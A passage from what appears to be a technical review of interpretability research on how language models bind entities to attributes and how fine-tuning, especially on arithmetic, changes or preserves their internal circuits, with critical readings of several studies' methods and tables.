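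They then scored every head in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on texts that pair 256 names with colours. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers more symbolic. Symbolic behaviour also predominated when the question was about the first pair, but gradually gave way to positional behaviour for later pairs. Some heads combined the two, such as one in layer 12 that scored fairly high on both.

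Under this definition, symbolic heads in late layers aren't evidence against a position signal. A token's vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, which can include a binding ID. A late head that uses that ID to find "the second pair" would count as symbolic, because the ID moves with the vector. The scores also describe only attention patterns, so they don't show which heads the answer depends on.

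### Several retrieval mechanisms at once

In longer lists, rank alone is not enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave models lists of 20 groups and found two further signals that help to retrieve the answer. They separated the signals by patching between pairs of prompts like these:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
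| Alternate prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They copied the residual stream at the last token from the alternate prompt into the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The resulting answer depends on what the copied vector contains:

- If it contains the rank of the requested pair, which is second, the model answers "jam". This is the positional mechanism.
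- If it contains the name in the question, Ann, the model answers "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer's own token, "pie", the model finds "pie" in the original and answers with it. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie" itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an alternate answer, "cod", that doesn't appear in the original prompt. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the alternate answer, but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer must have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

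The positional mechanism controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups, as if the model represented rank only roughly. The lexical and reflexive signals are more precise and helped to compensate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine models they tested, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

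They combined the three signals into a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P,\sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R].$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, and their weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ also vary with the group. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the probabilities of Gemma-2-2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that uses only the exact rank reached 0.44, less than the 0.50 for predicting that all groups are equally likely.

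Word order determines which of the two precise signals a model uses. In "Tim loves tea", the model can add information about Tim to its representation of "tea", but not the reverse, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. When asked who loves tea, the model therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a vector marked with "tea", so it relies on a pointer instead.

This applies to the 2024 box study, which used the order "the apple is in Box W". Because "apple" comes before W, the vector at "apple" can't contain that letter, so a lexical search at that token is impossible. Llama-7B would have to use rank, a pointer, or both. The study's position test could detect only rank. Its alternate prompts named different objects, so a pointer to one of them would have failed, like the pointer to "cod".

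The Position Transmitter heads may therefore carry a pointer as well as a rank. This would help explain why patching them produced the expected answer at most 38% of the time. Copying these heads' outputs from Goat-7B on the same prompt would transfer an improvement in either one, so the higher accuracy doesn't show which of the two arithmetic training improved.

The accounts therefore agree for short lists, where a binding ID tied to rank is enough, but both are incomplete for longer ones. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models represent a trait of the current entity and a trait of the previous one along largely unrelated directions, so a single token can hold information about both. However, the models made only limited use of the information about the previous entity.

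### Training the binding heads directly

If binding depends on a few heads, it should be possible to improve it by training those heads. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, tried this with computer code, where a model has to keep track of what each variable name refers to. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model, and Llama-3.1-8B, a general one. The task was to fill in a missing variable name, such as the `b` in `return a + b`.

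They scored each head by how much attention it pays from the use of a variable to its definition, and selected the eight heads with the highest scores. They then removed those eight, or eight random heads, and measured accuracy:

| Model and language | All heads | Without the top 8 | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
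| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Removing the selected heads did more harm than removing random ones in all four cases. But Qwen still filled in over 80% of the names correctly without the selected heads, so other components can often produce the right name. For Llama on Python, removing random heads did more than half as much harm as removing the selected ones.

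Zhao and Du argue that frequent surface patterns, such as punctuation, dominate the early stages of training and leave little signal for learning distant dependencies. They therefore fine-tuned the models with an extra penalty on the eight heads. For each head $h$, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2-(A_h^{\text{def}}-A_h^{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $A_h^{\text{def}}$ is its attention from the use of a variable to the definition, and $A_h^{\text{other}}$ its attention to a randomly chosen other token. If these are 0.30 and 0.15, the gap is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the penalty is zero.

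| Model and language | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharper attention, no target | Penalty on the top 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

The targeted training gained at least twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning in every case. The comparison method in the fourth column trains heads to concentrate their attention without specifying where, and it achieved 59% to 83% of the targeted training's gain. Much of the benefit may therefore not depend on directing the heads to definitions.

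The training also gave variable names five times the usual weight in the ordinary loss, so the penalty on the heads may explain only part of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty applied to eight heads, but LoRA changed matrices throughout the model, so those heads could have learned to attend to definitions partly because other components gave them better inputs.

Little of the gain carried over from one programming language to the other. Llama gained 4.0 percentage points on JavaScript when trained on JavaScript, but only 0.8 when trained on Python. Qwen gained 1.9 points on Python when trained on Python, but only 0.2 when trained on JavaScript. Across both models and both directions, the transferred gains were between 0.2 and 0.8 points, whereas ordinary fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy on the other language. Differences this small are weak evidence that the models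 use the same binding mechanism for both languages.

Zhao and Du also tested their method on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model must work out which of two things in a sentence a later reference is about. Qwen2.5-7B, the general version of the model, scored 0.679 before training, 0.845 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.874 with the penalty. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.710, 0.863 and 0.896. Both models trained on references in ordinary English text, not code, so the results show that the same kind of training can help with language, but they don't show transfer from code to language.

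This kind of binding also differs from the box task. In their training data, Zhao and Du treat the first appearance of a name as its definition and each later appearance as a use, so the penalty encourages a head to attend to an earlier copy of the same name. To find the apple in Box W, a model also has to connect the letter "W" to a different word, "apple".

### Does arithmetic training improve binding in general?

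Feng and Steinhardt, Gur-Arieh and colleagues, and Zhao and Du did not compare models before and after mathematics training. The claim that training on arithmetic improves attribute binding in general therefore rests on one task, the static boxes, and on evidence that different binding tasks share mechanisms. There is good evidence that they share binding vectors in short, regular texts, but only weak evidence that they share the heads that use those vectors.

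The gain was not consistent even across box tasks. In Kim and colleagues' test, FLoat-7B did worse than Llama-7B on the untouched boxes, although a model can get those right just by matching a repeated phrase.

The kind of data that produces general binding mechanisms is one reason to expect a wider effect. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. To check whether a model represented the rule separately from the tokens, they replaced its internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other and counted how often its answer changed to match the new rule.

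With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, this worked only 5% of the time, even though the model solved the task. With ten rules it worked 95% of the time, and with two rules and at least 500 tokens it worked almost always. It almost never worked when each token always had the same role in training, because the model could rely on the tokens themselves. Li and Webb found that some of the same kinds of variety determined whether binding IDs emerged in a second task, which paired entities with attributes.

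Goat-7B's training data had this kind of variety. The numbers changed from problem to problem, so the model had to copy them from the prompt and couldn't rely on a number always having the same role. That might have strengthened a general mechanism. But this explanation is only a guess, because Li and Webb trained new models, while Llama-7B could already bind attributes to entities before it saw any of these problems.

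Researchers could test this directly, with little compute, by giving Llama-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B the tasks about capitals, foods and shapes, with enough pairs that Llama-7B makes mistakes. If the arithmetic models did better, exchanging binding vectors between them and Llama-7B could show whether the binding IDs themselves had become easier to distinguish.

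## Small models whose original mechanism is known

The circuit searches couldn't show how many of Goat-7B's extra heads were new, because nobody fully knows what Llama-7B could do before the arithmetic training. Researchers can avoid this problem by building or training a small model themselves, because they then choose which ability it starts with. After fine-tuning, they can check whether that ability is gone or hidden.

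### A model that counts letters

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of small model. They compiled the first with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, from a program that counts how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The second kind had about 3 million parameters and was trained on strings generated by a formal grammar. Each string started with tokens that specify a task, such as counting the *a*'s in the last 40 positions.

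They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count *b*'s, and planted a shortcut in some of the training data by making the number of *b*'s exceed the number of *a*'s by a fixed amount. If that amount is one, a model that can already count *a*'s only has to add one to that count. It would correctly answer 8 for a string with seven *a*'s and eight *b*'s, but it would also answer 8 for a string with seven *a*'s and twelve *b*'s. Testing a model on strings without the fixed difference therefore shows which method it has learned.

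When every training string contained the shortcut, one compiled model scored 98.3% on new strings with the fixed difference and 0.2% on strings without it. Its attention stayed on the *a*'s. When no training string contained the shortcut, the model scored 98.8% on ordinary strings. It still attended to the *a*'s, but it also attended to the *b*'s.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. It changes the output of an existing ability but leaves the ability in place, so the model only seems to have replaced one skill with another.

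### Tests for a hidden ability

They looked for wrappers in the grammar-trained models by deleting neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) from the fine-tuned model. Let $\theta$ be a neuron's weights and $L$ the loss on the old task of counting *a*'s. Setting the weights to zero changes this loss by roughly $-\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta L$, so they deleted the neurons with the largest $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta L$. In models fine-tuned on the shortcut with a small learning rate (the size of each weight update), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, while accuracy on *b*'s fell. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on *a*'s by over 60%.

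This method searches for the deletion that most helps the old task, so some improvement is unsurprising. But deleting a handful of neurons seems unlikely to build a counter that wasn't already there. Jain and colleagues also checked that the pruned compiled model still gave a range of answers rather than always giving a common number.

Probing gave similar evidence. In most conditions, a linear classifier could read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's residual stream about as well as from the original model's. It did worse when the learning rate was higher and *b*'s had been rare in pretraining. However, a probe can detect information that the model no longer uses.

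In another experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with several tokens that meant "count", two of which appeared only in questions about *a*'s. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*'s using the ordinary token. Afterwards it failed to count *a*'s when the question used the ordinary token, but counted them perfectly with either of the two tokens reserved for *a*'s. This happened only when *b*'s had been common enough in pretraining. The result is the most direct evidence that the ability survived, because the fine-tuned model itself gives the right answers, without deletion or a classifier.

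They also measured how quickly further training on *a*'s restored the ability. For comparison, they used a model that had learned to count *b*'s but never *a*'s.

| Training before the test | Updates needed to count *a*'s well |
|---|---|
| *a*'s and often *b*'s, then only *b*'s | 100 to 1,000 |
| Almost only *a*'s, then only *b*'s | About 3,000 |
| Only *b*'s | About 4,500, with a higher learning rate |

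The comparison matters because a model that already counts one letter might quickly learn to count another, even without a hidden ability to do so. In the second row, where *b*'s had been rare, the model with the old ability needed only about a third fewer updates than the control. Fast revival is therefore strong evidence of a hidden ability only when it is much faster than learning in the control.

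The last test used more natural text. Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-parameter models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. In the harshest version, each training example paired a request for a twist with a story that had none. The table shows how often two models wrote a twist as they trained again on stories with twists.

| Updates on stories with twists | Trained to stop writing twists | Never saw twists in pretraining |
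|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model recovered faster, but the control eventually caught up. The percentages are noisy. Nearly all those reported for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

### When fine-tuning does destroy the old mechanism

When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, it learned to count *b*'s perfectly, but gentle retraining could no longer restore its ability to count *a*'s.

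A second compiled program shows that two models can learn the same task but differ internally in ways that accuracy on the task doesn't reveal. The program sorts the letters in a string and then outputs the one at a given rank. Fine-tuning trained the model to output the letter at a different rank. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the model kept the sorting step, changed only which letter it output, and reached 91.1% accuracy. With a rate of 0.1, it reached 99.3%, but the sorting step was badly distorted.

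Jain and colleagues' results support the claim that abilities tend to survive fine-tuning when the learning rate is small and the model can solve the new task by adjusting something it already does. This is narrower than their conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying abilities. Fine-tuning of large models often meets both conditions. But Jain and colleagues planted the shortcut that led to such small adjustments, which they call wrappers, and ordinary training data may not contain one.

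They also cite the box study as support. Its result is somewhat different, because arithmetic training improved the model's ability to do the box task instead of hiding it. The two results are still compatible, since arithmetic training may have helped partly by reducing interference from other heads, which would resemble removing a wrapper. However, the box study has no control like the one in the counting experiments, because there is no counterpart to Llama-7B that never learned to look things up.

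### Teaching a model to use facts it already has

Fine-tuning can also give a model a new way to retrieve stored information. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". The model must infer from the examples that each landmark is followed by its country, then recall that the Parthenon is in Greece.

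In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on invented facts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. In the training text, 80 filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute. The order of these tokens followed a different statistical pattern for each type of attribute, so it indicated which type came next, as the words "is located in" would. The model learned the facts well, but its accuracy was near zero when it was given a list of examples without filler.

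Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on such lists, using only half of the subjects, and it learned to complete lists about the other half too. It had learned the facts about those subjects in pretraining, so it needed a way to infer the type of attribute from examples, and that method was the same for every subject. Fine-tuning also worked when the lists contained one to five filler tokens, too few to identify the type reliably.

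### Which head changed

A simpler model, trained to show how this works, had one layer, three attention heads and no MLP blocks. In its pretraining text, a relation token, equivalent to the word "country", indicated the type of attribute. Two of the heads supplied the answer. The relation head attended to the relation token and raised the score of every attribute of that type. The subject head attended to the subject and lowered the score of every attribute that didn't belong to it.

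Here is how the two heads would combine for a question about the Parthenon's country, with landmarks in place of the arbitrary tokens:

| Candidate answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5th century BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1st century AD | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A bare list has no relation token, so the relation head has nothing useful to attend to. After fine-tuning, the head attended to the attributes in the examples, such as "Canada" and "Italy", and again raised the scores of all countries.

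The change is visible in the head's combined value and output matrix, which determines what it writes for each token it reads. Let $r_\ell$ be the vector of the relation token for type $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ the sum of the vectors of all attributes of that type. Leaving out a term that has no effect on the answer, the matrix changes as follows:

$$\sum_\ell u_\ell r_\ell^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_\ell u_\ell r_\ell^\top + c\sum_\ell u_\ell u_\ell^\top .$$

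The original term turns "country" into the set of all countries. The added term, with a positive constant $c$, turns any one country into the same set.

Vasudeva and colleagues derived this change mathematically by calculating the first updates of fine-tuning from idealised weights. The relation head has to learn what to write before it can learn where to attend. In the first update, the gradient for its query and key matrices is zero because the head writes nothing, whichever token in a bare list it attends to. But its output matrix begins to associate attributes of the same type. This makes attending to those attributes useful, so the head learns to do so in the second update.

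The evidence that the stored facts survive fine-tuning comes from the trained model, since the derivation assumes that the subject head's output matrix stays fixed. Vasudeva and colleagues plotted part of both heads' output matrices before and after fine-tuning, covering eight subjects, sixteen attributes, the eight relation tokens and a few others. The subject head's plot shows the same suppression of wrong attributes both times. The relation head's plot links relation tokens to attributes before fine-tuning, but afterward it links attributes to others of the same type. The comparison is only visual, and they don't report how much either matrix changed.

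The subject head had to change where it attends, but it still writes the same facts. A pretraining text is about a single subject, while a list mentions several, so the head has to attend to the last one.

Comparing circuits by their lists of heads can miss changes in what a head does. The same two heads produce the answer before and after fine-tuning, so the lists would match, even though the relation head now reads different tokens and performs a mapping it didn't perform before. Heads that Llama-7B shares with the arithmetic models could also have changed in this way.

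The small model's mechanism also depends on its training. With a different random starting point, the subject head can learn to raise the right attributes instead of lowering the wrong ones. When Vasudeva and colleagues pretrained the model on 2,048 subjects instead of 256, it still recalled the facts perfectly, but its heads matched the expected roles less closely and fine-tuning generalised less well to new subjects.

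### Adding numbers that have names

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a task that needs both binding and arithmetic. A typical problem is "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?", and the answer is 36. The addition is modulo 59, so numbers start again from 0 after 58; for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. Each sum had zero, one or two variables.

They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch, with one attention head per layer and an MLP block only in the second. It solves the example like this:

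1. In layer 1, the token "17" attends to the "b" before it and copies a tag for that variable.
2. Also in layer 1, the final "=" token attends to "b" and "19" in the sum and picks up the same tag for *b*.
3. In layer 2, the tag at "=" matches the tag at "17", so the head reads 17. It also reads 19 directly.
4. The MLP block adds the two numbers.

The tag works much like a binding ID, except that it encodes the variable's name and not its place in a list.

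The same MLP block performs the addition whether the problem gives the numbers directly or through variables, and its input was nearly identical in the two cases. When Exoo and colleagues bypassed the model's search for the right numbers and fed the two numbers straight into this block, it gave the correct sum for 99.94% of the 3,481 possible pairs.

This arrangement lets the model solve problems unlike those in training. The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs, in every form, and some variables appeared in only one of the two places in the sum. The model scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on variables in places where they had not appeared in training.

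Although training mixed all the problem types, the model learned the parts at different times. It mastered plain addition in roughly the first 5,000 updates. Between updates 5,300 and 5,400, its tag matching became much sharper and its accuracy on problems with variables jumped. It learned to handle the unfamiliar places last, around update 15,000, after it had learned to route one lagging variable correctly.

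### How addition can train binding

Exoo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why binding can develop once addition works. Their simplified model assumes that the tags are already in place and that the MLP block already adds correctly, so only the layer-2 matrix that matches queries to keys is left to learn.

Take a problem with one variable, whose value is $n$, and a plain number $m$. Suppose the head gives attention $\rho_m$ to $m$ and $\rho_n$ to $n$. Unless $n$ and $m$ are equal, their idealised MLP block gives these scores:

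| Answer | Score | With $\rho_m=0.9$, $\rho_n=0.05$ | With $\rho_m=\rho_n=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m+n$ (correct) | $2\rho_m\rho_n$ | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| $m+m$ | $\rho_m^2$ | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| $n+n$ | $\rho_n^2$ | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

At the start, the head attends mostly to $m$ because it has learned to read plain numbers in the sum, so the model would answer $m+m$. A little more attention to $n$ raises the correct answer's score at a rate of $2\rho_m$. The working adder therefore produces a training signal for finding the missing number.

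That signal has to change the matching matrix in a general way, and not just for one number at one place in the text. Each update strengthens the link between everything in the vector at $n$ and everything in the vector at "=". Over many problems, the number and its position vary, so their contributions become small. The variable's tag is in both vectors every time. If $t_v$ is the tag for variable $v$ and $p$ is the position vector of "=", the main part of the update is

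$$\sum_v t_v\,(t_v+p)^\top .$$

This term adds 2 to the attention score of a number whose tag matches the requested variable, and 1 to the score of a number with any other tag. The extra point directs the head to the right value. One update of suitable size is enough to produce this difference.

The argument applies only when there are far more numbers and text positions than variables. The trained model had 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 variables, so it doesn't meet the condition on positions. The argument therefore explains how this kind of matching can arise, but doesn't predict exactly how it arose in the experiment.

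### Would plain arithmetic be enough?

The study gives a reason why arithmetic training might strengthen binding. If a model can already calculate but sometimes retrieves the wrong number, training it to correct its answers will improve retrieval by its attention heads. Goat-7B's training was restricted to its attention matrices, as in the simplified argument, but FLoat-7B improved just as much without that restriction.

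But the argument relies on a training signal from problems with variables, and Goat-7B's problems state the numbers directly. Exoo and colleagues found that their model mastered plain addition while still doing poorly on problems with variables. It needed about one two-variable problem for every five plain additions to solve two-variable problems reliably. The worked solutions in Goat-7B's data may provide some practice at looking up values, because the model has to find intermediate results that it wrote earlier. One could test this by fine-tuning Llama-7B on sums with and without variables, keeping the calculations the same, and comparing the gains on the box task.

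In the small model, plain and variable problems share the adder. A shared adder would not explain the Llama-7B result, because finding an apple in a box requires no addition. For arithmetic training to help with that task, the two tasks would have to share heads that retrieve information.

Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in detail. In a second run, the same jumps in accuracy occurred at different times. Unlike Llama-7B, their model learned both skills from scratch. It also had only one head per layer and a single MLP block, which left little room for separate mechanisms. Llama-7B is far larger, so it could learn arithmetic with components that the box task never uses.

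## Fine-tuning on arithmetic: same components, different connections

Prakash and colleagues trained models on arithmetic, then examined how they recall which object is in which box. Wang and colleagues instead studied the task the model was trained on, using arithmetic problems that the base model mostly gets wrong. They argue that earlier studies found little change because those studies used tasks the model could already do. A model that starts out failing at a task may need to do more than improve the mechanisms it already has.

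They conclude that fine-tuning keeps most of the heads and MLP blocks in a circuit but changes many of the connections between them.

### Five tasks the base model does badly

Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers. The table shows its accuracy before and after ordinary LoRA training with rank 16 (the width of the small added matrices).

| Task | Example | Problems | Before (%) | After (%) |
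|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 7 + 12 = | 5,000 | 18.3 | 78.4 |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 2,000 | 39.8 | 95.5 |
| Continuing a sequence | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 5,000 | 15.7 | 83.4 |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 2,500 | 18.8 | 91.2 |
| Values of a linear function | y = 5x + 201 for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5,000 | 32.0 | 97.3 |

Wang and colleagues also used four other versions of addition and subtraction, with limits from 100 to 500. They repeated the addition and subtraction experiment with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B to see whether the results depended on the model.

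The researchers trained on 80% of the problems and used the rest to measure accuracy and find circuits. They looked for a circuit in the original model (checkpoint 0) and in ten later checkpoints. Each time, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%. For addition and subtraction, the corrupted prompt swapped the operation, for example 12 − 7 instead of 12 + 7.

Faithfulness was above 80% at every checkpoint for most tasks. The lowest value in the main experiment was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before training. But the base model gets most of these problems wrong, so its circuit largely describes how it arrives at wrong answers. A change in that circuit could mean that training rewired a working method, or that it gave the model a working method it didn't have before.

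### Counting the changes

Wang and colleagues measure how much a circuit changes with the formula

$$R=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}{n\,N}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of intervals between checkpoints, $c_i$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that enter or leave the circuit in interval $i$, and $N$ is the number of nodes (or edges) in the initial circuit. $R$ is expressed as a percentage.

An invented circuit with four heads, A to D, shows how this works:

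| Checkpoint | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A→C, A→D, B→C, B→D, C→output, D→output |
| 1 | A→C, B→D, A→output, B→output, C→output, D→output |
| 2 | A→C, A→D, B→C, B→D, C→output, D→output |

Two edges leave the circuit and two enter in the first interval, for a total of four changes. The second interval reverses these, adding four more. The initial circuit has six edges, so the edge change rate is $(4/6+4/6)/2$, or 67%. All four heads stay in the circuit, so the node change rate is zero.

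In Pythia-1.4B, the edge change rate was two to three times the node change rate for addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. Edges also changed more than nodes in the other tasks. The number of changes per interval fell as training went on, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the circuit settling into its final form.

Most of the edges that fine-tuning added to or removed from the addition and subtraction circuits were in the middle layers. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The circuits for the other four tasks relied more on later layers.

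Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and under AdaLoRA and IA3, two other methods that train few parameters, so the pattern did not depend on LoRA. IA3 trains the fewest parameters and changed the circuits least. OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models, changed most.

### Why nodes look more stable than edges

Node and edge change rates are not directly comparable. *Query Circuits* (2025) notes that a circuit can be specified by its edges alone, because its nodes are whatever those edges connect. A node therefore stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. If each edge had an independent 50% chance of disappearing, a node with four edges would still have a 94% chance of staying.

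Nodes in these circuits probably have many more edges than that. Pythia-1.4B has roughly 230,000 edges connecting about 400 heads and MLP blocks, by the same counting rule that gives GPT-2 small 32,491. Keeping 5% leaves about 11,500 edges, and each edge joins two nodes, so the average node has more than 50. The edges won't be evenly spread, but a typical node can lose most of them and still count as unchanged.

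A ratio of two or three is therefore weak evidence that training works mainly through connections. To interpret the ratio, one would need to replace the same number of edges at random and count how many nodes change. Wang and colleagues don't report this baseline.

The formula also adds up every change during fine-tuning, not just the difference between the first and last circuits. In the invented example, the edge change rate is 67% even though those two circuits are identical. Wang and colleagues' diagrams of Pythia-1.4B's initial and final circuits show many edges added and removed, so some of the change did last, but the change rates don't measure how much.

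The 5% cutoff can also exaggerate change, because an edge whose score drops from just above the cutoff to just below it counts as much as one that goes from essential to useless.

### Using the changed edges to guide training

If the changed edges mark the places where the model needs to adapt, giving those places more trainable parameters should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call CircuitLoRA:

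1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and find its circuit before and after.
2. Add up the edge changes in each layer and select the five layers with the most change.
3. Start again from the base model, with a higher LoRA rank in those five layers than in the other 19.

As a control, they also gave the higher rank to five random layers. The accuracies below are averages over all nine task variants, calculated from their published results.

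| Method | Rank in the five layers | Rank elsewhere | Trained parameters | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 16 | 16 | 0.88% | 86.3 |
| CircuitLoRA | 32 | 8 | 0.72% | 88.7 |
| Random layers | 32 | 8 | 0.72% | 84.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 32 | 32 | 1.75% | 88.5 |
| CircuitLoRA | 64 | 32 | 1.42% | 89.7 |
| Random layers | 64 | 32 | 1.42% | 87.3 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA, which matches the gap in percentage points between the first two rows. At the higher ranks, the gap is only 1.2 points. About 40% of the total gain at the lower ranks comes from the sequence task, where accuracy rose from 83.4% to 92.2%.

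The random-layer control is a more informative comparison than ordinary LoRA because it trains the same number of parameters as CircuitLoRA. CircuitLoRA beat the control by 4.0 points at the lower ranks and 2.4 at the higher ones, so the choice of layers seems to matter.

Part of CircuitLoRA's advantage may come from faster learning in the selected layers. For sequences, ordinary LoRA used a learning rate of 0.0003, while CircuitLoRA used 0.0006 in those layers at the lower ranks. It also used higher rates there for addition and subtraction. Wang and colleagues list no separate rates for the random-layer control, so comparing against it may not rule this out.

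Even if the whole gain came from choosing the right layers, it would show only that edge changes help find layers where extra capacity is useful, not that the new edges themselves produce the correct answers. As a practical method, CircuitLoRA also takes a lot of compute, because one has to fine-tune the model once to learn how to fine-tune it again.

### Joining the circuits of two subtasks

Wang and colleagues then asked whether the circuit for a two-step problem, such as (61 − 45) × 45, resembles the circuits for its two steps put together. They merged the addition and subtraction circuit with the multiplication and division circuit, and compared this union with the circuit they found for the two-step task. They counted how many of the highest-scoring edges each pair of circuits had in common:

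| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and two-step task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The union resembles the two-step circuit more than the single-task circuits resemble each other. But this doesn't show that both parts of the union are needed, because neither single-task circuit was compared separately with the two-step circuit. If the multiplication and division circuit alone shared 65 of the top 100 edges with the two-step circuit, merging the single-task circuits would have added very little.

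The corrupted prompts are a bigger problem. In the published examples, (43 − 7) × 21 becomes (43 − 7) × 88, so the subtraction stays the same. Anything the model computes before it reaches the changed number is identical in both prompts, and EAP-IG gives unchanged activations a score of zero. The search could therefore miss much of the circuit for subtraction, which is half of what the union is supposed to explain.

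The union was also useful for choosing layers in CircuitLoRA. The base model solved 0.9% of the two-step problems. Ordinary LoRA with rank 16 raised this to 61.1%, and adding extra capacity in random layers gave 62.3%. Selecting the layers with the union gave 65.5%, and selecting them with the two-step circuit itself gave 67.2%. Using the union therefore gave most of the circuit's improvement over ordinary LoRA without a circuit search on the two-step task, although the concern about learning rates applies here too.

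Addition and subtraction share 51 edges with multiplication and division, which may be the most interesting result for transfer. The two kinds of arithmetic seem to have many important connections in common, but without an unrelated task for comparison, it's unclear how many of those connections are specific to arithmetic.

### How much of the disagreement with the box study remains

Wang and colleagues present their result as a contrast with earlier work, including the box study, in which circuits only gained components. The two studies asked different questions, however:

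| | Box study | Arithmetic study |
|---|---|---|
| Task examined | Finding objects in boxes | The arithmetic the model trained on |
| Base model's accuracy | 66% | 10% to 47% on single-step tasks |
| What the search looks for | Heads at particular tokens | Edges between heads and MLP blocks |
| Main comparison | Runs the base model's circuit in the tuned model | Finds a new circuit at each checkpoint |

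Arithmetic training could change the connections in the arithmetic circuit and leave the circuit for boxes mostly unchanged, so both conclusions could be true of the same model. Prakash and colleagues also didn't count changes in individual edges, so their study can't contradict a claim about edges.

Prakash and colleagues' lists of heads were not especially stable either. Between the 72-head circuit in Llama-7B and the 175-head circuit in Goat-7B, 18 heads left their groups and 121 entered. Wang and colleagues' formula, applied to that single interval, would give a node change rate of 193%. Much of this comes from the larger number of heads allowed into the second search, so such rates depend strongly on the settings.

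The box study's claim of continuity has better support from a different test, in which the base model's circuit, run with the new weights, still gave 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't report the equivalent test, which would keep only the base model's edges in the fine-tuned model. Comparing that circuit's performance with the new circuit's would show whether the new edges are necessary or most of the changed edges are unimportant.

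Little of the disagreement therefore remains. A model plausibly needs more new connections to learn a task it can't do than to improve at one it can, and Wang and colleagues' results fit that idea. But none of these experiments compares the two situations using the same model and method.

### How much circuits vary without any training

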